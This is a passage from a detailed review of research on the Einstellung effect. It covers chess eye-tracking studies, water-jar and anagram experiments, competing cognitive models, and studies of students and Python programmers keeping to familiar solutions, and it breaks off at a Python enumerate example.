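The twelve students who knew more about baseball solved 15% of these misleading sets, compared with 40% for the twelve who knew less. Both groups solved 50% of the neutral sets, so the fans were not worse at the task overall. The fans also gave more wrong answers that came from baseball (31% against 11%), though a difference of that size could be chance. Each student saw only five misleading sets. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) later reported three experiments with the same kind of task.

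In 1989, Peter Frensch and Sternberg had bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Superficial changes disrupted novices more than experts, but experts had more trouble with deeper changes, such as the new bidding procedure Wiley mentions. The experts still played the altered game better than the novices.

Bilalić and colleagues reply that neither study tested experts in their own field. Bridge with different rules is a different game, in which nobody is yet an expert, and knowing about baseball doesn't make anyone an expert at word puzzles. The most knowledgeable student in Wiley's original experiment answered only 32 of 45 baseball questions correctly, so it is doubtful that the students were experts even on baseball. Bilalić and colleagues make the same reply to a study in which waitresses and bartenders misjudged the angle of water in a tilted glass, and add that a better-controlled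 repeat of that study found the opposite.

The reply works well against the baseball study but less well as a general defence of experts, because real fields do change their rules. Wiley cites a 1991 experiment in which expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply a tax law they had just read about, which ruled out some standard deductions. New tax laws are an ordinary part of an accountant's job, and Bilalić and colleagues don't discuss this case. They do cite a study of expert bushfire fighters, whose forecasts of a fire's spread reversed when the same problem came in a different context. Only a more senior expert dealt with both contexts correctly, much as the Grand Masters did in chess.

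Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "rigid". One is that experts do worse than less experienced people on the same problem, which the chess results clearly contradict. Bilalić and colleagues also tried the smothered-mate position on some players below Candidate Master level, and all of them missed the shorter win. The other meaning is that experts do worse than their own knowledge would allow. The chess results show this for everyone below the very top, because knowing a familiar solution can make a player miss a better one.

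Bilalić and colleagues argue that more expertise is the cure, because the strongest players were the least affected. But part of this difference may arise because stronger players find the better solution faster, not because they resist familiar ideas more. Even when no familiar solution was available, Candidate Masters took five times as long as International Masters to find the three-move mate. A player who needs 23 seconds to find a solution has a fair chance of seeing it during a brief second look, while one who needs two minutes has hardly any. To show that skill protects against the familiar solution itself, an experiment would have to match the difficulty of the better solution to each group's skill. In the second experiment, the easy position misled average players but no experts, which suggests that difficulty relative to skill explains a good deal of the difference.

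The range of positions also limits that conclusion. The three experiments used seven critical positions, which the experimenters chose because they expected a tempting first idea to hurt performance. One was too easy to affect any expert, and Candidate Masters' success rates on the other six ranged from 0% to 50%. The experiments establish that familiar solutions can block strong players, but not how often this happens in a normal game.

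### How good first ideas usually are

The harm a first idea does depends on how good first ideas tend to be. Some psychologists argue that experts do well to think of only a few options and choose the one that came to mind first, a rule called "Take-the-First". A 2022 experiment with 34 players, including grandmasters, supported the rule. Players often kept their first move, and their later ideas were worse on average.

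In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment online with 92 members of the German chess community, whose average Elo rating was below 2000. The players saw two tactical and two strategic positions. For each position, they had 15 seconds to choose a move, then 45 seconds to list other candidates, and then four minutes to decide on the best one.

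These players kept their first move as their final choice in 37.3% of cases. Experts rated the players' first moves slightly higher than their second, third and fourth ideas, but the difference could have been due to chance. Raab and colleagues conclude that the first idea is reliably the best only for more skilled players. They had predicted that better players would list fewer candidate moves, but players with higher ratings in fast online games listed more in every position.

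They also say that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, but their own averages make that doubtful. Experts rated the quick first moves at 2.32 on average and the moves chosen without time pressure at 2.93. The chess program Stockfish also rated the slower choices higher.

Together with the earlier results, this suggests that stopping at the first idea hurts club players more than Grand Masters. A Grand Master's first idea is usually good, so stopping there loses little on average. A club player's first idea is not clearly better than the next two or three. But club players changed their minds in more than 60% of cases, so they often didn't stop there. These positions also contained several reasonable moves and no planted familiar solution. Raab and colleagues had no version of each position with the first idea removed, so we can't tell from their data whether that idea kept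 players from thinking of a better one.

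## What eye tracking shows about blocked chess players

A player who misses a three-move mate may have stopped searching too soon or kept searching in the wrong place. Players' own reports don't show which happened, because those who missed the mate said they had looked for a shorter solution. In 2008, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet published an experiment in which they checked such reports against the players' gaze. Their paper, *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, shares its main title with the popular article that Bilalić and McLeod wrote six years later.

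### Where the Candidate Masters looked

The experiment used two new groups of Candidate Masters. One group saw the position with both the smothered mate and the three-move mate, and the other saw a version with only the three-move mate. Nobody in the first group found the three-move mate, but everybody in the second did.

Bilalić and colleagues compared where the players looked by picking out squares they considered crucial for one mate but not the other. (A square's name gives its column as a letter and its row as a number.) They assigned f7, g8 and g5 to the smothered mate, and b2, g7, h6 and h7 to the shorter mate. They then split each player's thinking time into the first ten seconds, the last five seconds before the answer, and four equal periods in between. For each period, they calculated the share of time the player spent looking at each set of squares.

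Players who had the smothered mate available looked at its squares throughout, even while they believed they were searching for alternatives, and spent little time on the squares of the shorter, three-move mate. Players without the smothered mate looked at both sets of squares about equally at first, and began to concentrate on those of the three-move mate shortly before they announced it.

Some squares counted towards one mate also matter to the other. The square h6 counts towards the shorter mate, but the knight also passes through it in the smothered mate. The knight's starting square, g5, counts towards the smothered mate, but from there the knight also guards h7, where the queen can deliver the shorter mate. These overlaps bias the measure in opposite directions, and both groups had the same squares, so the overlaps probably don't explain the difference between the groups.

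The last five seconds are harder to interpret. A player about to name the smothered mate has good reason to check it again, so looking at its squares then doesn't show that the player is stuck. The middle periods are better evidence, because players said they were looking for something else then. But some may have been looking for a way to shorten the smothered mate, which was sensible even though it didn't work.

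The blocked players don't seem to have given up too quickly. Bilalić and McLeod report that the five of them settled on the smothered mate after 37 seconds on average. The 2010 review gives the same figure as the average time that players who saw only the one-solution problem took to find the shorter mate. If both accounts are right, the blocked players searched for about as long as the others needed to succeed, so lack of time can't be the main reason they failed. But the identical figures are suspicious, and one of them may be for the wrong group.

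### The effect after the familiar mate is gone

As before, all the players who had missed the three-move mate found it once it was the only solution. But they took 78 seconds on average, about twice as long as players of similar skill who had never seen the first position. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the smothered mate kept distracting players even after it no longer worked.

With so few players, a single slow one could account for much of the gap. If four of the five had taken 37 seconds and the fifth about four minutes, the average would be 78 seconds. The players had also just searched for a shorter mate and concluded that there was none, so they may have been slow to reconsider. Seeing the familiar solution first would still have caused that delay, but through their belief about the position rather than by continuing to draw their attention.

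Either way, the delay strengthens the evidence from the earlier experiments, because it suggests that any help players got from seeing nearly the same board twice was smaller than the harm.

The players did not realize they had missed anything. When the experimenters told them that the same quick mate had been available on the first board, one answered, "No, it is impossible", and insisted that it must be a different problem. Bilalić and McLeod describe people in this state as "literally blind" to details that could lead them to a better solution. The recordings don't establish literal blindness, because they show where players looked and not what they took in.

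### A good move and a blunder

Nobody who saw both mates found the shorter one, so Bilalić and colleagues couldn't compare successful and unsuccessful players on the same position. Sheridan and Reingold were able to make this comparison. They tested 17 experts, with Canadian ratings from 1876 to 2580 (average 2223), and 17 players they call novices, who were active but unrated club players rather than beginners.

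Everyone saw twelve positions and had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each. Eight were fillers that hid the purpose of the experiment, with solutions ranging from checkmates to defensive moves. Each of the other four seemed to contain a familiar checkmate in one corner of the board, but a black piece made the mate impossible. One looked like a smothered mate, but a bishop guarded the square the knight needed. The best move in these four positions was always outside the corner.

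In one position, the familiar move was a bishop check, which was good but not the best. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. The blunders in the other three positions lost material or badly weakened White's position. No expert played any of them, and most novices avoided them.

Skill may still have mattered despite the equal numbers in the first position. The nine experts who resisted the bishop check all played one of the two best moves, and across the four positions the experts' moves were much better than the novices'. Sheridan and Reingold didn't test a version of the position without the bishop check, so they can't say how many of the other eight experts would have found a best move in one. Some might simply have misjudged an unfamiliar position.

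Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder gives feedback, because a player who works out its consequences sees that it fails and has a reason to search for another move. They add that the smothered mate in the earlier study may have made players feel they had already solved the problem, which would have weakened their motivation to keep searching.

The players had to produce this feedback themselves by thinking ahead, without an opponent's reply or a failed test to reveal the flaw. The suggestion therefore applies to flaws that a player of that strength can foresee within three minutes, and it gives no reason to expect the same success with flaws that take longer to work out. A player who rejects the familiar move may also choose a mediocre alternative and miss the best one.

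Seventeen experts faced three blunders each and made no mistakes in the 51 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true error rate for positions like these could be as high as about 6%, so experts were clearly good at spotting this kind of flaw. The contrast with the good move is much less certain because it rests on the single position with the bishop check, and anything unusual about that position could have produced it.

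The order of the positions adds to the doubt. Every player saw the position where the familiar move was good third, and the positions where it was a blunder seventh, ninth and twelfth. By the time they reached the blunders, players had examined at least one tempting mate that did not work, and may have been more suspicious of the next. Sheridan and Reingold could have ruled this out by giving different players different orders.

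### The mate that was not there

After the session, Sheridan and Reingold showed the players the four test positions again and asked what they had been thinking about the familiar corner. Two of the eight experts who had chosen the bishop check, Ba7, had failed to rule out a nonexistent checkmate. One said, "I was actually wrong to think that Ba7 leads to checkmate." Four of the eight novices had made the same mistake.

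These two players missed a flaw in their plan: a black piece prevented the mate they were counting on. The mistake was easy to overlook because the move was good anyway. It also affects how to count the eight experts, because someone who believes that a move gives checkmate has no reason to look for a better one. Two of the eight may therefore have missed the improvement because they missed the flaw. The other six knew, or at least suspected, that there was no forced mate and still preferred the bishop check. Several experts were not sure that it was the best move.

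In the blunder positions, by contrast, every expert said they had ruled out the familiar move. This difference could be chance, since only two of 17 experts failed in the one position and none failed in 51 attempts at the others. If the difference is real, a likely reason is that players check a move more carefully when it gives something up. A false mate that loses nothing if it fails is closer to a silent flaw than a blunder that loses a queen is.

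Players gave these explanations from memory, with a dotted line already marking the relevant corner, so some may have made their original thinking sound neater than it was. But an expert is unlikely to falsely admit missing a defender, so the admissions are more believable than the claims to have seen everything.

### Does the gaze move before the idea?

Sheridan and Reingold divided each player's time on a position into four equal parts and measured how much of each part the player spent looking at the familiar corner. That share showed no clear decline among the experts and novices who chose the bishop check. The nine experts who played a best move looked at the corner less and less. In the blunder positions, both experts and novices gradually looked away from it.

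Since all these players saw the same board, the difference can't come from the position. It could come from skill, because the experts' ratings spanned 700 points and Sheridan and Reingold don't compare the ratings of those who succeeded and those who didn't. It could also result from the move each player chose, because players probably look at the area around their chosen move while checking it, whether that is the corner or elsewhere.

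Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022), in *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, criticize the chess studies because a successful trial may include time when the player already knows the answer, and dividing the trial into quarters doesn't remove that time. They therefore used a water-jar task made of many short problems, so they could examine the problems a person had solved by the old method just before discovering the new one.

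Ninomiya and colleagues showed sixty Japanese undergraduates five jars in a row on a screen, A to E. The students learned to reach a target amount with C − D − E, which uses the middle jar and the two on the right. After eight practice problems, they were given fifty that they could also solve with C − A, which uses the middle jar and one on the left. In one of these, the jars held 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41 units and the target was 14, which is both 79 − 24 − 41 and 79 − 65. The researchers excluded nine students who saw the shortcut on the first of the fifty problems, and five others for different reasons. Of the remaining 46, 31 eventually found the shortcut, although the practised method worked on every problem.

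The gaze comparison covered 21 of these finders and the 15 students who never found the shortcut. On each of the two problems before they first reported the shortcut, the finders still answered with the practised method but already spent more time than the non-finders looking at the jars on the left. At the start of the regular practice problems, the groups did not detectably differ, although with so few people the analysis could rule out only a large difference. As practice went on, the non-finders' gaze shifted towards the jars used in the practised method, while the finders' gaze changed little.

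This is better evidence than the chess recordings that the difference in gaze comes before the discovery, but it has limits. Four of the students whom Ninomiya and colleagues excluded had found the shortcut and kept using the old method for a while. Others may have done the same without saying so, or may have partly worked out the shortcut before they could state it as a formula. The result also does not establish that looking at other jars causes the discovery, since a student who suspects that there is a shortcut will naturally look at the unused jars. An experimenter would have to direct people's gaze to find out whether it does.

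Results that Mario Graf reported at an Austrian psychology conference in 2022 fit the same pattern. In his six eye-tracking experiments, people who failed to solve a problem could not turn their attention away from its irrelevant parts, while solvers could. His abstract does not describe the problems or give the number of participants, so it adds little about timing.

### What looking time leaves out

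Across all four test positions, Sheridan and Reingold's experts and novices spent almost the same share of their time looking at the familiar corner, but they spent that time quite differently, as the averages below show. A visit is an unbroken period of looking at the corner.

| Gaze on the familiar corner | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the first look | 0.41 seconds | 0.72 seconds |
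| Share of looking time | 62% | 63% |
| Separate visits | 27 | 18 |
| Average length of a visit | 2.4 seconds | 3.4 seconds |

The number of visits is useful because looking time alone can make a successful player appear stuck. Looking time is high when a player cannot drop the familiar move, but also when a player has found a better move elsewhere and wants to know how it will affect the pieces in the corner.

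In the position with the bishop check, the nine successful experts visited the corner more often than the players who chose the check. The gap widened over time, even though the total share of time the experts spent looking there was falling. Sheridan and Lahaye (2014), in *Psychological warfare and Einstellung effect*, describe experts looking away from the familiar solution and then back at it, especially near the end. Some of the experts recalled thinking about the corner in this way. One had wanted to bring a knight into play and planned its route towards the black king.

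That interpretation is plausible but relies on a few remarks that players made afterwards. Frequent short visits could also be a habit of strong players, who also made more of them than novices in the blunder positions. Counting visits therefore helps to rule out a simple interpretation of looking time, but it can't show what a player is thinking on any particular visit.

Strong players can also see much of a position without looking directly at it. Reingold, Charness and colleagues found in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (2001) that experts take in a much larger area at once than weaker players when the position is realistic. When asked to detect a check on a very small board, experts also looked between pieces more often. Sheridan and Reingold's experts must have relied on something like this, because they started each position looking at the centre and their eyes reached the right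 corner in under half a second.

This is a bigger problem for the smothered-mate study. The squares of the two mates are next to each other, so an expert looking at g8 can probably see g7 and h7 as well. Sheridan and Reingold compared a whole corner with the rest of the board, which is a safer division. The equipment was precise enough to distinguish single squares (its error was under half a degree, and a square was about 3.4 degrees wide), but it recorded only where the eye pointed, not how much of the surroundings the player took in.

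People can move their attention without moving their eyes, which Koevoet and colleagues take as well established in *The costs of paying overt and covert attention assessed with pupillometry* (2023). A chess player can also imagine a position several moves ahead, in which the important pieces have left their current squares. The eye-tracking recording would be identical whether a player looking at the knight on g5 was following it through the smothered mate or thinking about the squares it guards.

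### Anagrams, where the gaze does something else

Ellis and Reingold looked for the same bias outside chess. They asked sixty Canadian undergraduates to make five-letter words from three letters in the middle of a screen and two of the three single letters around them. The middle letters formed a word in half of the problems and were scrambled in the other half. For example, a solver might see CUT or TCU surrounded by O, H and an unneeded letter, and the answer would be TOUCH.

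The familiar word slowed students by about two seconds on the problems they solved, from an average of 13.4 seconds with scrambled letters in the middle to 15.3 seconds with a word there. They also solved slightly fewer of the problems with words (51.7% against 53.8%), but that difference could easily be chance. The two-second delay is tiny compared with the chess results, but each student attempted 72 problems, so it is a more reliable finding than many of the larger ones from chess.

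When the middle letters formed a word, people's first look at them was much shorter, and so were their later looks, while their looks at the single letters became longer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if familiar things hold the gaze. Ellis and Reingold think a word is easier to remember, which frees the eyes to go elsewhere, but harder to take apart and combine with new letters. They suggest that the word may still have captured people's thinking in a way that eye tracking can't detect, perhaps by steering them towards words with a similar sound or spelling.

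A familiar idea may still capture people's thinking when they look away from it, but that possibility weakens gaze as a test. If looking at the familiar idea is evidence of capture, and looking away is compatible with hidden capture, then gaze alone can't count against capture. The evidence has to come from the slower solutions, and gaze can only help describe how the delay arises.

People's eyes also follow habits unrelated to the problem. *Incorporation of prior knowledge and habits while solving anagrams*, another eye-tracking study, reports that routines such as moving between adjacent letters strongly influence the search. Ellis and Reingold kept the layout the same whether or not the middle letters formed a word, so such habits can't explain their result. In chess, the familiar corner differs from the rest of the board in many ways besides familiarity, and the share of time a player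 spends looking at either area means little without a comparison group.

The anagrams also differ from the smothered-mate positions because the familiar word is not a solution. A smothered mate wins the game, so a player who thinks of it has an answer and may go over it again. CUT is too short to solve a five-letter anagram, so people have little reason to keep looking at it once they have read it. The gaze bias may therefore depend on having a solution worth checking. That would explain why it appeared with the smothered mate and the good bishop check, faded when the familiar move was a blunder, and did not appear with the anagrams.

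## Why a first idea blocks a better one

An explanation of the Einstellung effect has to cover why a familiar solution comes to mind first and why a better one doesn't follow. Theories of memory mostly address why the familiar solution comes first. Some psychologists propose that the better one doesn't follow because the first idea steers attention, while others propose that people have good reason to stop looking once they have an answer.

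### Competition by past success

ACT-R is a general model of human thinking that runs as a computer program. Its practical knowledge consists of rules of the form "in this situation, do that". Several rules may fit a situation, but only one can act at a time, so they compete. Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, define the utility of a rule as

U = PG − C

where P is the estimated probability that the rule will achieve the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost, usually in time. The rule with the highest utility wins, but utilities vary randomly from moment to moment, so a weaker rule sometimes wins. The probability of choosing rule *i* is

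e^(Uᵢ/t) ÷ (the sum of e^(U/t) over all competing rules)

where t is the amount of randomness, typically about 0.5. P is the share of past attempts that succeeded. Each rule starts with a few imaginary attempts, so that one early result doesn't push the estimate to 0 or 1.

In the water jar problems, suppose that getting the right amount of water is worth 4 units, and that using the long method takes away 1 unit and using the short method takes away 0.5. Each method starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so both have a P of 0.5. The long method then has a utility of 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 and the short method has a utility of 1.5, and the solver picks the long method 27% of the time. Five successful practice problems with the long method raise its P to 6/7 and its utility to 2.43, and the solver then picks it 86% of the time.

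| Successful practice problems | Chance of using the long method next | Failures needed before the short method is likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0 |
| 1 | 58% | 1 |
| 5 | 86% | 3 |
| 40 | 94% | 24 |

The exact figures depend on invented values, but the pattern resembles what Crooks and McNeil found. Early practice changes the choice most. A long record of success also reduces the effect of each new failure, which could explain why students often got stuck on the one-solution problem only after long practice.

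*Making Heads or Tails out of Selecting Problem-Solving Strategies* (Lovett and Anderson, 1995) tested the idea on 68 students. Each student had to build a stick of a given length, either by adding to a short stick or by cutting down a long one. Both strategies always looked equally promising, but the program secretly changed the sticks by a pixel or two so that one strategy worked more often. Across 90 problems, the students came to prefer that strategy. The model's predictions closely matched the students' pooled choices but were much less accurate for individual students.

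The students could see when a strategy had failed. In a two-solution problem, however, the familiar method works, so each use adds another success and no failures. The formula also assumes that both methods are already available to choose from, but a Candidate Master who overlooks a three-move mate hasn't compared it with the smothered mate.

### Stored cases and finer patterns

In Gordon Logan's 1988 instance theory, each experience with a problem leaves its own memory. When a similar problem comes up, these memories race against each other and against slower general reasoning, and the fastest determines the response. Suppose a player has thirty memories of smothered mates and ten of a rarer mate, all equally fast on average. The smothered mate wins three races out of four. With ten times as many memories of each, it still wins three out of four, but the response comes sooner.

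Experience of this kind makes a player faster without changing which idea tends to come first. But in the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, stronger players were more likely to see the supposedly rarer solution first on three of the positions. International and Grand Masters did so in 24 of 36 attempts, Masters in 12 and Candidate Masters in 4. For the rarer solution to come to mind first two thirds of the time, a player would need twice as many memories of it as of the familiar one, which would make it the more common solution. ACT-R has a similar difficulty, because the familiar rule should have the longer record of success.

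Bilalić and colleagues think template theory explains the result more easily. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon developed this theory from earlier work. It holds that chess players store groups of pieces as units called chunks, some of which grow into templates, larger patterns with slots for details that vary. With experience, players learn to distinguish positions by finer details, and they can link each pattern to its own moves. A strong player may therefore see a rare move first because it fits the exact position, even if a more common move fits most positions of that type. Bilalić and colleagues cite, as evidence that players store such detail, experiments in which people remembered positions less well after the experimenters had shifted part of the board or mirrored it.

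The argument depends on the rare solution being rare for the players who saw it first. The experimenters decided which solution was familiar, and nobody counted how often each player had met either one. A Grand Master may have seen the "rare" pattern hundreds of times, in which case ACT-R and instance theory can explain the result too. Template theory also has to explain why every Grand Master noticed the smothered mate first in the other experiment. Gobet was one of the paper's three authors, so the comparison was not neutral. Gobet and his co-authors concede that ACT-R could probably account for the memory experiments by storing more precise patterns.

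Whichever theory of memory is right, Bilalić and colleagues add a second stage, in which a player who has retrieved a solution spends a few seconds looking for a better one. Most of the new candidates probably also come from memory, and a weakly stored pattern may come to mind too late. If the player stops looking early enough, that delay alone would make them miss the better solution. Stronger players do better at both stages.

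### The attention cycle

In their 2010 review, Bilalić and colleagues argue that the first idea actively directs attention. Once a schema is active, the person notices more that fits it and less that doesn't. This seems to confirm the schema, so it stays active and keeps directing attention, while the person believes they are searching with an open mind.

The eye-tracking experiment supports the first half of this cycle, because the blocked Candidate Masters kept looking at the squares of the smothered mate while they believed they were searching elsewhere. It doesn't test the second half, that what they saw strengthened their belief in the schema. To test that, an experimenter would have to measure players' confidence during the search, or direct their gaze and see whether their confidence changed.

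In a two-solution problem, the person correctly confirms that the first idea works. If the first idea is flawed, the cycle would also have to keep the person from noticing the flaw or taking it seriously. Bilalić and colleagues think it can do both. But Sheridan and Reingold's experts rejected every familiar move that was a blunder, so the cycle evidently breaks when a player can foresee the flaw.

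In one position, the familiar move lost by force, yet several experts still missed the best move. This suggests that even a serious flaw in a familiar idea may not stop it from blocking a better one.

### When stopping is reasonable

A third possibility is that people miss the better solution because looking for it isn't worth the effort. This is the approach of resource-rational analysis, which Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe as understanding thought as the best use of limited mental resources. The central trade-off fits in one inequality. It makes sense to keep looking for a little longer only if

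p × g > c

where p is the chance of finding something better in that time, g is how much better it would be, and c is the cost of looking.

Suppose a problem has a long solution and a short one, and someone has just solved it the long way. They think five more seconds of looking would give them a 10% chance of finding a shortcut, which would save four seconds. The expected saving is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 seconds, less than the five seconds spent looking, so they should stop. If they expect fifty more problems of the same kind, the shortcut would save 200 seconds. The expected saving is then 20 seconds, so they should keep looking.

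Binz and Schulz built a more detailed model and applied it to data they reconstructed from Luchins's thesis, including conditions in which he put people under time pressure or alternated types of problem. A preprint of the paper (Binz and Schulz, 2021) lists the model's three principles: people prefer solutions that take little physical effort, avoid demanding computation, and learn which solutions their environment tends to require. The model reproduced all the effects in the data, but only when it included all three principles.

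In models of this type, a person starts with a habit, and departing from it takes mental effort. *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (Grau-Moya, 2015) measures that effort by how far the final choice probabilities are from the habitual ones. The chance of choosing a method is then proportional to q × e^(bU), where q is its habitual probability, U its usefulness and b the resources available for thinking. If the habitual probability of the long method is 90% and that of the short method is 10%, but the short method is one unit more useful, someone with b = 1 chooses the long method 77% of the time. Someone with b = 3 chooses it 31% of the time.

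Independent evidence supports both parts of this picture. Kool (2010) found that people tend to avoid mentally demanding options, and that incentives affect how much they do so. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) supports the part about habit. It reports that choices shifted gradually towards people's prior preferences as time ran short, and that a similar rule that left out those preferences fitted the data worse. If time pressure only made people more erratic, their choices would have become more random instead.

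The stopping rule works less well for chess. The players had unlimited time, so they had little to lose by looking further, and their task was to find the shortest win. Stopping after eight or nine seconds was reasonable only if they thought a shorter mate was very unlikely.

They may have thought so because they had searched less widely than they realized. Suppose a player thinks there is a 50% chance that a shorter mate exists, and that a ten-second search would find it nine times out of ten. If the player searches and finds nothing, the estimate should fall to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). But if the player spent those ten seconds looking at the smothered mate, the failure to find a shorter one is not evidence against it, and the estimate should stay at 50%. A player who didn't notice this bias in attention could therefore reasonably conclude that there was probably no shorter mate and stop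 looking.

### Which results separate the explanations

The table compares what the explanations imply. Some entries are inferences, because psychologists developed most of these theories for other purposes.

| Explanation | More skill | The familiar method visibly fails | More time | A warning to look for something better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success (ACT-R) | Helps if the better method has its own record of success | Weakens the habit, but slowly after long practice | Little change | Little change |
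| Stored cases (instance theory) | Speeds up both solutions | Little change at first | Lets slower memories arrive | Helps if people then search longer |
| Finer patterns (template theory) | Can bring the rarer solution to mind first | Prompts a new search | Lets slower memories arrive | Helps if people then search longer |
| Attention cycle | Unclear | Breaks the cycle if the person notices | Little help while attention stays put | Little help unless it redirects attention |
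| Reasonable stopping | Makes a search more likely to pay | Makes a search worthwhile | Helps | Helps |

Warnings are the best way to tell the explanations apart, and their results support different explanations for different tasks. After Luchins warned his subjects not to be blind, many found the short method, so they had probably just not looked for it before. The chess players were already looking for a shorter solution, and most still failed to find it. The idea that people reasonably stop searching once they have a method that works therefore explains the water-jar results better than the chess results.

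Many of Crooks and McNeil's most practised students never found the short method, even after the long one stopped working. A solver who weighs effort against benefit should have looked for another method at that point. A habit that weakens slowly explains this better than the stopping rule does, although a model that includes habit, such as Binz and Schulz's, can also account for it.

The results on time are harder to interpret. Rokeach's subjects were more rigid when they had less time to think, as both reasonable stopping and slow retrieval would imply. But unlimited time did not help the chess players, because they didn't use it. In the second chess experiment, Candidate Masters who missed the best move searched for a median of 22 seconds, compared with 9 for the International and Grand Masters who missed it. The weaker players did not give up sooner, so lack of effort doesn't explain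 why they missed it more often.

Skill is mainly relevant to the theories of memory, and the evidence on those theories depends on which solutions are labelled familiar and which rare, labels that are doubtful. An experimenter could settle the matter by teaching players two new patterns, having them practise one more than the other, and then showing them positions whose details favour the less practised one. If template theory is right, players who have learned those details should see the less practised pattern first.

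### One mechanism for many biases?

Bilalić and colleagues propose that the attention cycle also underlies many other biases. They mention political experts who keep their theories after their predictions fail, and people who demand stronger evidence against their views than for them. They also give examples from memory and perception. People who see the names of some American states then recall fewer states than people who see none, and people who briefly see a black three of hearts often report a red one.

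In each case, something already in mind affects what comes next, but the process seems to differ. People trying to recall the names of states have nothing to look at, so competition between memories is a simpler explanation than selective looking. Someone who applies a stricter standard to unwelcome evidence has noticed it but judged it unfairly. Even in puzzles similar to those used to study the original effect, the gaze pattern found in chess did not always appear. In the anagram experiment, the familiar word slowed people down even though they looked away from it sooner.

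Researchers who favour the resource-rational approach claim to explain many of the same biases. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes cognitive biases in general as the best available trade-off between the consequences of an error and the time needed to reduce it. We can't choose between the two proposals from a list of similar-looking biases because, as Lieder and Griffiths point out, infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation.

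Bilalić and colleagues suggest testing their hypothesis, for example by recording people's gaze and spoken thoughts during the water-jar task or tests of confirmation bias. Brain imaging might show whether the same circuits direct attention in each case.

If the same mechanism causes both the Einstellung effect and the neglect of contrary evidence, the chess results should extend to missed flaws, and a person whose first idea hides a better solution should also tend to overlook that idea's flaws. Bilalić and colleagues cite accidents in which experienced nuclear power station controllers kept to practised routines after a malfunction had made them inappropriate. Those controllers missed a flaw, but accidents have no control group, so we can't tell whether they would have noticed the problem if the routine hadn't come to mind.

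## Experiments on programmers writing code

Programmers constantly reuse familiar solutions, usually for good reasons. A programming plan that has worked before is quick to write and easy for colleagues to recognize. To demonstrate the Einstellung effect in programming, an experimenter therefore has to show that a familiar plan kept someone from a better solution they could otherwise have found. Few researchers have tried to show this. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier research, describes only one study of fixation, which concerned designing software rather than writing code.

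### Students who kept to one approach

Obispo, Castro and Rodrigo (2018), in *Incidence of Einstellung Effect among Programming Students and its Relationship with Achievement*, gave 73 computing students in the Philippines three problems, with forty minutes for each:

- Rainfall: read daily rainfall figures until −999 appears, then print the average of those that aren't negative.
- TF: read letters until # appears, then print T if they were all T, F if exactly one was F, and X otherwise.
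- Adding Machine: read numbers and print the sum of each run between zeros, stopping at two zeros in a row. The input 9, 5, 7, −3, 2, 0, 3, 5, 0, 0 gives 20 and 8.

One common approach is a single loop that processes each input as it arrives. Another is to read all the input before processing it. Obispo and colleagues sorted the programs by approach and counted how often each student repeated an approach. They also used a short test of basic programming to split the students into novices and intermediates.

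| Group | Same approach in all three | Same approach in two | No repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (40) | 9 (23%) | 8 (20%) | 23 (58%) |
| Intermediates (33) | 15 (45%) | 10 (30%) | 8 (24%) |
| All (73) | 24 (33%) | 18 (25%) | 31 (42%) |

Students with higher test scores repeated themselves more (a correlation of 0.47), and those who repeated themselves more also got more parts of their programs right. Obispo and colleagues conclude that the Einstellung effect helped the students.

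But the researchers measured reuse, which is only half of the effect. A single loop can solve all three problems, and the researchers don't identify a better approach that the students missed. They point out that students mentioned alternatives in a survey afterwards, but knowing another way to write a program doesn't mean the students missed a better one. The researchers also concede that the survey questions were too broad.

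The scoring also exaggerates the link with skill. Most students with no repeats had written programs with so many errors that the researchers put the programs in a separate "Error" category, which never counted as a repeated approach. A student who tried the same loop three times and failed badly each time would count as showing no effect. Among students with at least one repeat, 53% of novices and 60% of intermediates used one approach throughout, a gap that could easily be chance. This is a crude correction, since it also leaves out students who really did vary their approach. The link between reuse and performance has the same weakness, because students whose programs mostly failed scored low on both.

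The order of the problems comes closer to a proper test of the Einstellung effect. Forty students received the Adding Machine problem last, after two problems with nearly the same structure, and 33 received it first. If the earlier problems had blocked a better approach, the students who started with the Adding Machine should have done better on it. None of the students who started with it solved it, while at least six of the others got a program to run. The practice seems to have helped more than any mental set from the earlier problems hurt.

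Some students also watched a short video showing two ways to solve the Rainfall problem. Obispo and colleagues call the video's effect significant and say that it increased reuse, but they report p = 0.29. If the video had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up about 29% of the time, so the result is not good evidence that the video made students more or less fixated.

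In a later study, *Investigating Functional Fixedness among Novice Student Programmers*, Talandron-Felipe and Bonifacio (2019) asked thirty first-year students to solve three problems using indexOf, a Java command that finds the position of one piece of text inside another. The students knew this use, but the problems required others, such as checking whether a sentence contains the word "love". The researchers counted every failure to solve a problem with the command as functional fixedness. By this measure all thirty students showed it at least once, but only six solved any of the problems. Because the two studies treated failed programs differently, a student who simply couldn't program would count as fixated in this one but as unaffected in the earlier one. The students said that they had got stuck on the command's usual purpose, but only after the researchers had explained functional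 fixedness to them.

### Python developers and their habits

Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving*, did specify a better solution. They chose four small tasks in the programming language Python that people often solve in a way that works but that a style guide discourages. One task was to print every item in a list with its position. Many programmers count through the positions and look up each item:

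```python
for i in range(len(letters)):
    print(i, letters[i])
```

Python's `enumerate` supplies the position and the item together:

```python
for i, letter in enumerate(letters):
    print(i, letter)
```

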